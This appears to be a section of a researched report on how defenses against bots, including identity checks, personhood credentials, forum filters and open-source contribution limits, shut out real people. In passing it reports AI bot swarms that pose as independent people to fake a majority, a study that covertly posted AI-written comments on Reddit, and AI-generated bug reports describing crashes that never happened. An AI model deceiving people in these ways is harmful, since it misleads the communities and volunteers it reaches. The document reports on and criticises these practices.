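If neither puzzles nor behavior can identify a person, a site can ask for a passport and a live video of the person's face. Oommen and Sharma (2026) studied how such checks affect blind and low-vision people who use American government services in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*. They analyzed 219 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 people, although the paper puts the number of interviewees at 13 in places.

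One woman photographed her identity card again and again, but an automated quality check rejected every picture. The site gave her no usable error message and no other way in, so she lost access to letters about her benefits. Another participant left the login page to get a code from her email and had to start again each time she came back. Some participants also had trouble at offices, where the terminals had no raised keys or braille. They had to bring a friend to read the screen and then say their Social Security number aloud in the waiting room. Even a Reddit user who had been writing code since the early 1990s gave up after trying for a week to verify their identity with Social Security.

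Oommen and Sharma point out that such failures also weaken security. People who need a benefit keep trying to get it, so they give helpers their passwords or send by post what they can't upload. One participant knew someone whose tax benefit went to a thief who had changed the bank details. Many interviewees found the telephone easiest to use, but agencies now have reason to trust calls less because AI can clone voices.

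This study is the most direct evidence for premise 3. Agencies tightened their checks partly because AI can now fake faces and documents, and the new steps are designed for applicants who can see. But the study is small, its participants were recruited through mailing lists, and it can't show how common lockouts are. AI also isn't the only cause of the tighter checks. When the Social Security Administration removed telephone verification for many services in 2025, it was under pressure from the government's cost-cutting office and was also closing local offices. After protests, it exempted applications for disability benefits and Medicare from the in-person requirement.

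The best objection to the premise, also found in the study, is that much of this exclusion comes from careless design. One participant could use Apple's Face ID without help because it guides the user with sound and vibration, but needed a sighted person's help with another company's face check. Another had proved his identity on a video call, where a trained employee told him how to hold his papers. These fixes exist and should be standard. But the video call needs an employee for every applicant, which becomes expensive when most applicants are bots and some of them can fake a face on video.

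Age checks put similar barriers in front of people who have nothing to do with fraud. Australia has barred children under 16 from social media since December 2025, and Britain requires pornography sites to make sure their visitors are adults. A site has to check everyone to keep out the young. In *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) compare four approaches: verifying age from documents, estimating it from a face, inferring it from behavior, and relying on parents. They count discrimination and exclusion among the main side effects, along with the loss of privacy and anonymity. Estimating age from a face again requires choosing a threshold, which can shut out a 19-year-old who looks younger.

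Age-verification laws exist to protect children, so this report shouldn't count the people they shut out as harmed by an AI arms race. But these laws show how such checks develop once the law requires them. According to Porcelli, one company handles the checks for over 60% of the sites that verify age in American states that require it. The company often collects face photos and identity documents, along with the name of the site the person wants to visit.

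### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is supposed to avoid most of this. It is a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, ideally without revealing who. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general idea, in which each issuer gives an eligible person at most one credential. Porcelli's Clear Human Web is a detailed proposal for Europe. World, a company project that scans people's irises, is already running.

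An issuer first has to confirm that someone is real and hasn't enrolled before. World uses a camera called the Orb to scan people's irises, since no two are alike. Porcelli would rely on identity checks that governments have already done. European Union countries must offer their residents a digital wallet holding an official identity record, and each person's record must be unique within the country.

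The holder then has to prove this to websites without being tracked across the internet. Suppose Ines wants to join the printing-press forum. In Porcelli's design, her wallet shows her record once to an issuer, which gives her browser a limited supply of digital tokens. The issuer signs them with a blind signature, which works like signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper. The signature comes through onto the sheet inside, but the signer never sees the sheet and can't recognize it later. The forum checks the signature and learns that a real person is behind the application, but not that it's Ines. The issuer doesn't learn that she applied to the forum.

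Finally, the system has to stop her from opening a thousand accounts. One method computes a code from her credential and the forum's name. She gets the same code every time she visits the forum, so the forum can detect a second account, but she gets a different code on every other site, so nobody can connect her accounts across sites. World does something similar. Porcelli's simpler tokens aim to let each person appear as only a fixed number of visitors per site in a given period, but the limit will work only once the wallets stop people from enrolling with the issuer under several names.

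If this worked, someone with the 8.1 million bots in the threshold example would need 8.1 million people's credentials to sign them all up. Bots could no longer outnumber people just because they are cheap, and sites wouldn't need to guess from behavior who is human. That is why Catalini and colleagues regard better identity, rather than better filtering, as the defense against floods of machine-made material. People could also use agents openly. Porcelli's design admits a program if a person vouches for it within their own quota, and World has released tools that let an agent show that it acts for a verified human.

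The credential verifies only the person, who can still post any amount of machine-written text. The forum's moderator might therefore get fewer applications and still not know whether a person wrote them.

World has verified only about 18 million people by its own count, or roughly one in 450 people alive, so a site that accepted only its credential would shut out nearly everyone. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports that the company behind World has laid off staff and plans to shrink its presence in most countries. Regulators in Spain, Brazil, Kenya and elsewhere have objected to World. It now plans to charge apps to check credentials, which will remain free for the people who hold them. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October 2026 it launched tools for banks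 that combine face checks, credentials and verification of AI agents. A credential that began as an optional extra for cryptocurrency users could therefore become something a person needs to open a bank account.

### Who would still be shut out

Filters tend to exclude people who look unusual. Credentials would exclude people no issuer will vouch for, and the two groups would partly overlap.

The simplest case is losing the phone that holds a credential. If the issuer replaces lost credentials readily, a dishonest holder can report one lost, sell it and collect another, but if it demands strong proof, an honest holder may wait weeks. Cancelling the old credential when issuing a new one solves much of the problem, but the issuer still has to decide whether the person asking is the real owner. That check is another filter with its own threshold, and its mistakes do more harm. A wrongful block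 today keeps Ines out of one forum, whereas losing her only credential could keep her out of every site that requires one.

Porcelli defines a person, for the purposes of the design, as someone who holds the official identity record. This excludes an undocumented migrant in Paris and someone in Nairobi who wants to join a European forum. An iris scan doesn't need papers, but it needs a working scanner nearby, and World is leaving many of the places where one is hardest to provide.

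The obvious remedy is to accept several kinds of proof. One of Oommen and Sharma's interviewees wanted this, because any single method leaves somebody out. But even if each issuer gives a person only one credential, that person can collect one from every issuer, so a site that accepts five issuers may face five accounts per person. That still seems a good trade, because five accounts per person would do much less harm than unlimited accounts.

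Renting is harder to deal with. Idena, an earlier system, verified people by having them all take a test at the same moment. Porcelli notes that some then rented out their keys to others who controlled many at once. If 1% of World's 18 million holders did the same, 180,000 identities would be available to rent, and each could open an account on the printing-press forum, which might have 2,000 members. A small community is exposed to identities rented anywhere in the world, even if all its own members are honest.

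If a credential rents for $5, a fake account costs a thousand times as much as solving a half-cent puzzle. But a spammer who can send 1,000 messages before the site notices is back to half a cent per message. A site that can recognize a banned holder's code can keep that credential out for good. Porcelli's tokens don't allow this, because they are designed so that nobody can link two visits. That protects Ines from being tracked, but it also prevents a site from banning someone who rents a credential.

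Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) suggest in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that if poor people regularly sold their credentials to wealthy AI systems, others might start to trust poor people's credentials less in general. Fewer people would then believe a valid credential held by someone who had never sold one. The paper also describes a scenario in which checking strangers becomes so difficult that people trust only those they know offline, such as old schoolmates, and a small closed elite forms. Nobody has observed either outcome, but the first resembles the way lenders and insurers have often judged people by their neighborhood.

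A site could stop most credential renting by scanning the holder's face or eye at every use. This leads toward what Leibo and colleagues call the human-as-biometric-signal scenario, in which people have to pass a scan to vote, use a bank, sign a document or hold a secure conversation. They also have to approve what their AI agents do, so they either lose much of the day to scanning or approve requests without reading them. Approving requests unread brings back the security hole the scans were meant to close. Leibo and colleagues also see a threat to dignity, because a scan confirms only that a person is unique, and passing it may come to matter more than someone's worth as a friend or an artist.

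The point about dignity seems overstated for occasional checks, since most people show a passport at a border without feeling diminished. The point about attention is stronger. A person who approves 200 requests a day is probably not reading them. A valid scan would then show that a human was present, but not that anyone had made a decision.

Credential issuers would also have a lot of power. They can refuse someone, cancel a credential by mistake, raise their fees or leave the country. Blind signatures limit what an issuer can see, but Porcelli cites research showing that a malicious issuer can still trace people through the values it signs in a batch. Having many issuers would help, though Catalini and colleagues expect verification to favor large, established platforms, whose records of past fraud make each new case easier to judge. They also expect platforms to demand proof that a human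 is watching, because agents that browse for people don't look at advertisements. A platform might then turn away Ines's honest agent to protect its advertising income, while giving security as the reason.

World's position is particularly awkward because Sam Altman, who co-founded the company behind it, also runs OpenAI, whose models make it harder to tell people from machines. Someone who saw that problem coming might reasonably want to build a solution, so his two roles don't make the credential bad. But a person whom World wrongly refuses needs another way to prove she is human, or an authority that can overrule World, and the cryptography that can keep her name secret doesn't give her a right of appeal.

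## Social and public spaces filled by machine accounts and text

A forum could admit every real person who applies and still lose them. Once Ines joins, she has to find the other people among the machines, and if that takes her whole evening, she will stop trying. Of the machines' advantages described in premise 4, volume matters most in conversation.

### When posting stops paying

Doucet's example of a used-car market that empties in this way comes from a 1970 article by the economist George Akerlof, which the website Price of Thinking calls the founding paper of information economics. Suppose owners value their used cars at anything from nothing to $10,000, with every value equally common, and any buyer would value the same car at 50% more. Every car should sell, but buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all of them have the same price. If that price is $6,000, owners who value their cars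 at more than $6,000 keep them. The average car still on offer is worth $3,000 to its owner and $4,500 to a buyer, so no sensible buyer pays $6,000. If the price drops to $4,500, more owners of good cars withdraw them, and the average car left is worth only $3,375 to a buyer. However far the price falls, the average car on offer is worth only three-quarters of it to a buyer, so eventually no cars sell. The designer Frank Chimero likes the model because it doesn't require anyone to be evil or stupid.

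Taking part in a forum takes time and patience. Suppose a member gains 10 from meeting a person, loses 5 from meeting a bot, and loses 2 either way through the effort of taking part. If people make up a share p of encounters, the member gains 10p − 5(1 − p) − 2 on average, or 15p − 7. Posting is therefore worthwhile only while p is above 7/15, or about 47%.

If all members were alike, they would all leave at that point. Real members care about the forum to different degrees. Someone who values meeting a person at v, rather than 10, stays only while p is above 7/(v + 5). Suppose 900 bots join a forum of 1,000 members, who fall into five equal groups with v at 4, 6, 10, 16 and 30.

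| Round | People | Bots | People's share of encounters | Who leaves next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 900 | 52.6% | Groups with v = 4 and v = 6 |
| 2 | 600 | 900 | 40.0% | Group with v = 10 |
| 3 | 400 | 900 | 30.8% | Group with v = 16 |
| 4 | 200 | 900 | 18.2% | Group with v = 30 |
| 5 | 0 | 900 | 0% | Nobody is left |

Members of the middle group left because 400 less committed people had already gone. In the first round, the bots alone had not been enough to make the middle group leave. Everyone eventually left the forum, but if there had been 700 bots instead of 900, the departures would have stopped with 400 people still there.

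In *AI: Markets for Lemons, and the Great Logging Off*, Doucet imagines a man on a dating app who has been strung along for money by a series of fake women. He becomes dismissive toward every woman who seems interested, including the real ones. This would make the problem worse, because meeting a real person is then worth less too, which lowers v for everyone still there.

Several things can stop the departures from spreading. If members can spot bots easily, so that meeting one reduces their benefit by 1 instead of 5, the same 900 bots drive away only the 200 least committed people. The same number leave if members spend half their time with people they already know. But a newcomer from the middle group who knows nobody would meet people in just 47% of encounters and gain almost nothing by joining. Spammers may also lose interest in a forum with nobody left to fool, although those who post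 links to raise search rankings don't need readers.

The standard remedy for adverse selection is better information. Used-car buyers can now look up a car's history or take it to a mechanic, as Doucet points out, and phones show who is calling. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), which simulates a lemons market in AI systems, also holds that full disclosure solves the problem. Personhood credentials would be the equivalent for forums.

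### What the bot counts measure

In June 2026, Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, announced that bots had overtaken people online for the first time. Bots made about 57% of the web requests Cloudflare counted. If the forum model applied to those requests, people's share of about 43% would be below the 47% threshold, and people would already be leaving.

The share of web requests that come from bots doesn't show how often people encounter bots online. Thubron (2026), in *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet*, repeats an example of Prince's in which someone shopping for a camera might visit five websites, while an AI agent on the same errand might visit 5,000. At those rates, machines would make half of all visits even if only one shopper in 1,001 used an agent. Thubron adds that people still account for most of the time spent watching, scrolling, posting and arguing.

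Bots were already in the majority during 2025, when people made 43.5% of requests for web pages, according to Cloudflare figures reported by PPC Land. The Indian Express' *Do AI bots now outnumber humans online?* (2026) reports that Prince admitted the date of the crossover was unclear because the data is "a bit messy".

A harsher critique, flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, notes that bots make up the majority only of requests for HTML, the code of the page itself. About two-thirds of all the traffic Cloudflare carries is human. The post also says that search engines and companies gathering training data send far more bots than shoppers do, and that Cloudflare sells a service for charging such visitors. These are fair points, though "lying" seems too strong. Counting all traffic also overstates the human share, since a person's browser fetches the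 pictures and scripts on a page, which many crawlers skip.

Bots that only read websites can still hurt people indirectly. In Ma and Wong's NPR report *Bots outnumber humans online*, Avani Wildani, who used to lead AI research at Cloudflare, compares the web to a road that billboards paid for. Bots are like trucks whose drivers ignore the billboards, so someone has to start paying tolls, and it may be the cars. A panelist in IBM's *The web's top user?* expects more websites to put content for people behind paywalls. Readers who can't afford to pay would lose access even if no filter mistook them for bots.

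Counts of text better reflect what people see online. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 5 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for AI detectors' errors. They estimate that by August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI wrote or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

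The increase came mainly from sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other sites link to them, giving more weight to links from well-linked sites. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the lowest tier, which includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, but on only 11.6% in the highest. People who browse by following links therefore see less AI text than the overall figure suggests. Much of it may be nothing like spam, since Ines's page would count if she asked a chatbot to tidy up her description of a tea towel.

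*When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026) cites an estimate that bots produce about 20% of social media talk about global events. If people produce the other 80%, even the least committed group in the example would stay. The payoffs in that example are invented, but on this estimate a typical large network is not close to losing its users.

### Whether people are leaving

Digg is the clearest case of bots helping to close a forum. It was once a popular site for sharing news, and its founder, Kevin Rose, bought it back in 2025. The new version opened to the public on January 14, 2026, and within hours spammers arrived, hoping to exploit the old name. According to TechSpot (2026), the company banned thousands of accounts and brought in outside tools, but it still couldn't be sure that votes and comments came from people. The site closed after two months. Digg's readers relied on votes to find links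 worth their time, so fake votes left them, like Akerlof's car buyers, unable to tell good from bad.

disassociated's *AI spam, the latter day internet, force digg.com offline for now* (2026) quotes a statement in which Digg blamed not only bots but also people's loyalty to the communities they already had, which it called "a wall". Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) also reports that Digg had failed to establish itself against older rivals, so it might have closed even without the bots. The two causes make each other worse, because a new forum has few friendships to keep people there while it fights off bots. New forums on the open internet may therefore disappear well before old ones.

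Reddit, which has the loyalty that Digg lacked, seems to have held up better. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for practical advice, such as legal or computer help, with 90 hobby communities. ChatGPT can answer practical questions but can't do someone's hobby for them, so if it were replacing people, the advice communities should have shrunk relative to the hobby ones. Over the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by about 5% relative to the hobby communities and the same months a year before. The results rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

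Earlier studies had found declines of 8% to 25% on Reddit and on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers' questions. Ibrahim and Zaki reran their analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found apparent effects just as large. Activity in different kinds of community had already been diverging, so a study without the right comparison could mistake that trend for an effect of AI. In their own results, for example, posts to communities for idle curiosity fell by 18%, but those communities had already been shrinking at about that rate.

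They also checked whether bots had replaced the people who left. In samples running to November 2025, the share of posts written by AI had risen only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. Hiding even the smallest decline reported for Reddit would have taken an extra rise of 5.1 points. The share of replies written by AI rose no more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones.

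This is good evidence that people hadn't stopped asking strangers for help, and it counts against a general exodus. It doesn't show how many bots Reddit has, because Ibrahim and Zaki compared one part of the site with another. If bots had moved into the knitting and legal forums at the same rate, the two increases would have cancelled out.

Some smaller findings do point toward unraveling. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) reviews a study in which even simple bots lowered people's attachment to particular Reddit communities and reduced direct interaction between members. It also cites research on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, where the arrival of AI images led to fewer new sign-ups and more similar themes. As with Digg, the loss was among newcomers. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026), a study of retweets about the Black Lives Matter protests, found that activist communities with denser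 ties to bots tended to lose more of the ties among their human members, though the link was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis.

### A forum with no people

Moltbook, a site much like Reddit, started the way the unraveling forum ends, with only AI agents posting. It launched in January 2026, and its slogan includes the line "Humans welcome to observe", according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that by October 6 about 185,000 active agents had written 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments, an average of nearly 78,000 comments a day. A person who read one comment every ten seconds for eight hours a day would get through fewer than 4% of them.

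Moltbook is weak evidence that machines push people out of other places, because people never had a place there to lose. It does show what happens to a forum when posting takes almost no effort. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes how forms of government, religion and mutual aid appeared within days, but concludes that what the agents produced looked like a society and had little substance. Advertising appeared just as quickly. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) classed 13% of posts as promotional in the first two days and 28% from February 3 onward, a week after the site opened.

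Many of the agents may not have been independent. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) looked for accounts that posted several times within seconds, repeated themselves or acted in step with others. It flagged 66% of the 174,458 agents it studied as coordinated fakes, and a manual check of 200 of these found that 94% had been flagged correctly. A few people running scripts may therefore control what looks like a crowd of machines. This is slightly encouraging for forums like the one on printing presses, because a few people are easier to find and ban than a hundred thousand.

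### Fake crowds and false accusations

Bots can mislead a forum even when people outnumber them. Suppose the printing-press forum's 100 members are split evenly over whether to start charging a fee. Fifty bots join and all argue for the fee, each in its own style. The forum now seems to favor the fee by two to one. Two-thirds of encounters are still with people, so nobody feels crowded out, but members see a majority for the fee when the people on the forum are evenly split.

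*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses "swarm" for a group of bots that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions and need little supervision. Older networks of fake accounts could be detected because they posted the same text at the same time. A swarm avoids this pattern and can stay in a community for months. People rightly give more weight to an opinion that many others have reached independently, and a swarm makes its coordinated posts look like independent opinions.

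The evidence that such campaigns change minds is weaker than the evidence that they are possible. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that 1% of users saw 70% of the material in Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They think the cost of human labor limited that campaign, and that AI removes the limit. This is plausible, but they make clear that much of what they say about swarms is a forecast.

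A disputed experiment on Reddit came closer to a field test. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Users who had come to argue with other people had no say in the experiment, and the forum's volunteer moderators learned of it only when the researchers told them. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026) cites a news report titled "'Unethical' AI research on Reddit under fire", and another, from March 2026, saying that Reddit might soon ask to see users' faces to keep AI bots out.

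Once people know that some accounts are fake, they start to suspect real ones. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studied a Reddit community whose members guess whether pictures and other media are real. Over time they caught more AI-generated media, but the odds that they would mistake something real for AI also rose, by about 16% a month. Their suspicion of everything grew at much the same rate, so they were becoming warier without getting better at telling real media from AI.

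Some people may attract more suspicion than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an AI detector over nearly 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts by users who were probably autistic and 1.5% of the rest. The gap is small, and some of the flagged posts may really have come from AI. Still, a person is in effect wrongly blocked when other forum users decide she is a bot, and she has nobody to appeal to. Schroeder and colleagues expect people to make such accusations deliberately to discredit opponents.

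They also expect readers and ranking software to rely on follower counts, verification badges and fame when they can't tell who is real. Attention would then go to celebrities, politicians and big brands, and ordinary people would be seen less and less. Digg's next version fits this prediction worryingly well. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* reports that it returned as a site that follows 1,000 people involved in AI, picked from their connections on the social network X, with Sam Altman at the top. The January version let anyone post links and vote, whereas people without the right connections can read the new one but won't be among the 1,000 it follows.

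Relying on established names has some advantages. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that a return to professional journalism could reduce the noise and make it clearer who is responsible for a claim. They also expect platforms to act before their users leave, because platforms sell advertisers access to those users. But fake accounts inflate the activity figures that attract advertisers, so a platform may prefer to keep bots at a tolerable level rather than remove them.

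Friendly swarms wouldn't solve the problem. Schroeder and colleagues argue that they would be at a disadvantage, because their owners couldn't ethically lie or impersonate people and because outrage spreads better than civility. And if defenders flooded a platform with messages, people would have just as much trouble finding one another, even if every message were true and clearly labeled.

### Stories, letters and lawsuits

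Editors, judges and lawmakers can't leave when machine-written text arrives, because their job is to read what people send them. In 2023 the magazine Clarkesworld closed to new stories after a flood of machine-written submissions. As far as its editors could tell, these came from people who had pasted its guidelines into a chatbot and submitted the result. Suppose a magazine can read 1,000 stories a month and receives 1,000 from people, so it reads them all. If 9,000 machine-written stories arrive as well and the editors pick at random, each human story has a one in ten chance of being read. Writers are still free to submit, but they may not bother at those odds, which makes this a case of displacement.

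Clarkesworld's reopening suggests that a flood of machine-written text need not shut an institution for good. But Schneier and Sanders doubt that any editor or program can keep telling human writing from machine writing. They think a magazine that wants only human work will have to limit itself to authors it trusts. That would protect established writers, but an unknown writer with a good first story would have no way to earn that trust from the magazine.

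Other institutions have responded to AI by using it themselves. Courts use it to sort a growing pile of filings, many from people without a lawyer, and academic reviewers use it to judge papers that AI may have written. Unlike a magazine, a court can't close to submissions for a few months, so if it falls behind, everyone with a case waits longer, including people who have never used a chatbot.

But many of these filings and letters come from people who had something to say and couldn't say it well. Rich people have always been able to hire someone to write for them, and well-funded scientists could pay for help with their English. Schneier and Sanders think it's good that everyone else can now get this help. They judge each use of AI by who gains power. A citizen gains some when she uses AI to tell her representative about her own life, but a lobbyist who uses it to invent 1,000 citizens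 takes power from the public.

Letters that residents write with a chatbot's help arrive in the same inbox as letters from invented people. Suppose 300 residents write to a councillor about a bus route, some with a chatbot's help, and a developer sends 3,000 invented letters on the other side. If the councillor's staff can't tell them apart, they will probably stop giving letters much weight, and the residents will lose most of the benefit of the chatbot's help. Residents who write badly may still be better off than before chatbots, because few people read their letters closely then. Those who wrote well by hand lose the most. The councillor could hold a public meeting instead, which would keep out bots but also exclude residents who work evenings.

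### Retreat and its critics

Doucet expects people to move to closed spaces if open ones become hard to use, and in late 2022 he made seven predictions about this shift. Big open networks would give way to smaller, separate ones. Accounts verified as human would become more valuable, and platforms would use the bots as a reason to collect passports. People would value private company more, and some would deliberately live offline while others became more absorbed in life online. Cultures built around family and face-to-face contact would do better than others. House prices would keep rising as people paid more to live near each other.

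In *How many of my predictions*, Doucet invited people on the forecasting site Manifold to bet on how many of his predictions would come true by the end of 2027. Bets from 22 people put the number at four or five. Even a high score wouldn't prove much about bots, because Doucet will judge the result himself, and house prices were already rising and group chats already growing before chatbots arrived. He acknowledges that he could be wrong, partly because he assumes that AI won't be a perfect substitute for human company. If people came to like talking with bots as much as with other people, they wouldn't mind meeting one and would have no reason to log off.

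The idea of a retreat is older than the bots that Doucet worries about. In 2019, Yancey Strickler, a co-founder of the fundraising site Kickstarter, thought the internet was becoming like the dark forest in Liu Cixin's novels, where every civilization hides because any other might destroy it. People were hiding in newsletters, group chats and invitation-only boards, he thought. The writer Maggie Appleton later listed the predators as advertisers, tracking bots, clickbait creators, influencers and trolls, and then extended the idea to AI-written text. Most of the predators on her original list were human, so AI can't be the only cause of the retreat.

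Venkatesh Rao goes further in a piece on the "dead forest", published in a section of his newsletter, Contraptions, that he writes with AI. He argues that private groups have drifted so far apart, each with its own jokes, assumptions and history, that their members can no longer talk to outsiders even if they want to. He thinks AI didn't cause this and mostly recycles what people wrote in public before they moved to private groups. He supports his argument mainly by comparing the groups to black holes. The comparison may exaggerate how closed they are, because a person can belong to a family chat, a union and a chess club, and repeat in one what she heard in another.

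Private groups also have advantages. Members know who else is there, and nobody designed the place to keep them scrolling. Schroeder and colleagues agree that such groups can be more civil and safer, though members may meet fewer people who disagree with them.

Erin Kissane, who writes about the social internet at wrecka.ge, objects that retreating works only for people who already have money, a reputation and a strong circle of contacts. Young people, newcomers and anyone who has to keep finding customers still need the open internet. So do people organizing help after a disaster, who can't know beforehand which strangers they will need. Ines needs the open internet for her shop as well as her hobby.

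Kissane also thinks the forest image hides who is responsible, because it makes the danger seem natural when particular companies built the platforms and chose what to reward. A few years ago, more than 90% of Facebook's users lived outside the United States and Canada, but the company devoted only 13% of its moderation resources to them. People in neglected countries might have lost a usable public space even without chatbots. If companies made these choices, they or their governments can make better ones. Kissane wants people who know how to build networks to build better public places instead of leaving them to those who do the damage.

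She has in mind many smaller networks, each with its own local rules and some links to the others. That would suit the printing-press forum in most ways, but its one volunteer would have to keep bots out in his spare time. Digg lasted only two months against them, even with paid staff, outside security tools and a famous founder.

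## Software projects, app stores and who may take part in them

A bad change to a program can reach millions of computers before anyone notices it, so it is usually harder to undo than letting a bad member into a forum. Many programs still depend on strangers for fixes and improvements. Anyone may read the code of an open-source program, use it and suggest changes. Someone who finds a fault can report it or submit a fix as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge new code into the project. The maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide what to accept.

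Outsiders have contributed a great deal to curl, a program that transfers data across networks. It has more than 20 billion installations and has merged changes from 1,465 people, according to lead developer Daniel Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se. Most people who report a security flaw to curl have never contacted the project before, and many use pseudonyms. Ignoring strangers would save the maintainers a lot of work, but many real flaws would go unreported.

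### What it costs to read a report

Suppose a project gets 20 security reports a week, each takes two hours to check, and 5% describe a real flaw. The maintainers then spend 40 hours, a full working week, to find one flaw.

| Reports a week | Share that are valid | Hours spent checking | Real flaws found | Hours per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| 20 | 15% | 40 | 3 | 13 |
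| 40 | 15% | 80 | 6 | 13 |

If the reports get better, finding each real flaw takes a third of the time. But if the number of reports also doubles, checking them takes 80 hours instead of 40, and the maintainers have six flaws to fix instead of one. The scarce resource is the time of people who know the code well enough to judge it. *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, published by GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, makes the same point about pull requests. AI can now produce one in seconds, but reviewing it takes as much work as before.

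### Curl's two floods

In April 2019 curl set up a bug bounty, which paid people for finding security flaws. It led to 87 confirmed flaws and more than $100,000 in rewards. Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) reports that over 15% of submissions in earlier years were real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% were in 2025. ITPro's *Curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that seven submissions arrived within 16 hours in January 2026. One report shown in Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), described a crash that never happened in a function that didn't exist.

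Stenberg had already tried gentler remedies, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. He asked people submitting reports to say whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day, and shaming them publicly worked only a little.

Curl stopped paying rewards for reports of flaws at the end of January. Stenberg gave three reasons: AI-written junk, a decline in the quality of reports written by people, and the many reporters who seemed more interested in finding fault than in helping. He decided against charging a fee to submit a report, partly because it would put off some people with real findings. Ending the bounty may also put people off, especially those who look for flaws for a living, but it doesn't stop anyone from reporting one.

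By April the junk reports had gone. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities back at 15 to 16%, with reports arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. According to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg thinks the main cause was better AI tools rather than the end of the rewards, since many other projects saw the same change.

The good reports were harder to cope with than the bad ones. Curl received a report every 50 hours on average in 2025 and one a day by April 2026, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*. For several days in October 2026, it received about ten a day, Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of October 24. At two hours each, ten reports a day would take 140 hours a week, and according to Stenberg's slides, each report actually takes hours to days. More volunteers would help, but the security team is difficult to enlarge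 because it needs rare skills and does much of its work in private.

In July 2026 curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports, except from customers with paid support contracts, so that its maintainers could rest. It reopened on August 3. For that month, a company could pay for attention that an unpaid volunteer with a serious finding couldn't get. Since October 26 curl has asked people to report minor flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Attackers can read those reports too. Stenberg admits this gives them slightly more time to exploit a flaw, but he sees no way to avoid this.

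Some people tell him to ignore anything made with AI. In *ignore the slop* (2026) he answers that ignoring a real flaw because a machine found it doesn't make users safer. This makes curl an awkward case for premise 3. The fake reports fit the argument's wide definition of an attack, since people sent them to gain at the project's expense. But by July most reports were accurate, and curl shut out people who were mostly helping. Defenders can therefore exclude people even when hardly anyone is attacking, because accurate AI-made reports also take up maintainers' time.

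Premise 4 looks stronger here. In the months before October, curl received hundreds of vulnerability reports, and Stenberg found signs of AI in every one. Several people running similar tools often report the same flaw, so someone who spends a weekend reading code by hand may find a flaw that others have already reported. If this happens regularly, she has been displaced as a bug hunter. But many of those who reported before her are also people, and some of them couldn't have found a flaw without AI.

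### Limits on outside contributions

At first, Stenberg worried less about pull requests. In January he wrote that curl ran about 200 automated checks on each one, so nobody had to look at it until it passed. By October he was seeing a steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests, some from people who didn't seem to understand the code their agents had written. Curl now limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI.

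GitHub has built several such limits into its site. Since February 2026, projects have been able to turn off pull requests or accept them only from approved collaborators, according to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). In June, GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) announced a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, from which projects can exempt people they trust. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes a maintainer of Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software, who says that enthusiastic users were already sending too many similar requests and that AI sped this up. A maintainer of AutoGPT, an AI agent project, says the cap has made the team want to review pull requests again.

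A cap of two does little harm to Ines, the tea-towel seller, who has one four-line fix to offer. It mostly slows down frequent contributors, including some very useful ones. Accepting code only from collaborators keeps Ines out completely, however good her fix is.

Vouching falls somewhere in between. Mitchell Hashimoto's Vouch is an experimental system in which a trusted maintainer must vouch for people before they can take part. In early 2026, Ghostty, a terminal program, was moving to an invitation-only model that required people to discuss a change before sending code. Discussion gives newcomers a way in, but it also takes up maintainers' time, and AI agents can join in too. If maintainers respond by vouching only for people they already know, Ines will have nobody to vouch for her.

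GitHub has also considered software that would compare each pull request with a project's own rules and pick out those worth reading first. This need not bar anyone, but maintainers may never read a request that is always ranked last. Another plan would automatically lift the cap for people with signs of trust, such as an old account, membership of an organization or a pull request that the project has already merged. A filter used much the same signals when it rejected Ines's fix.

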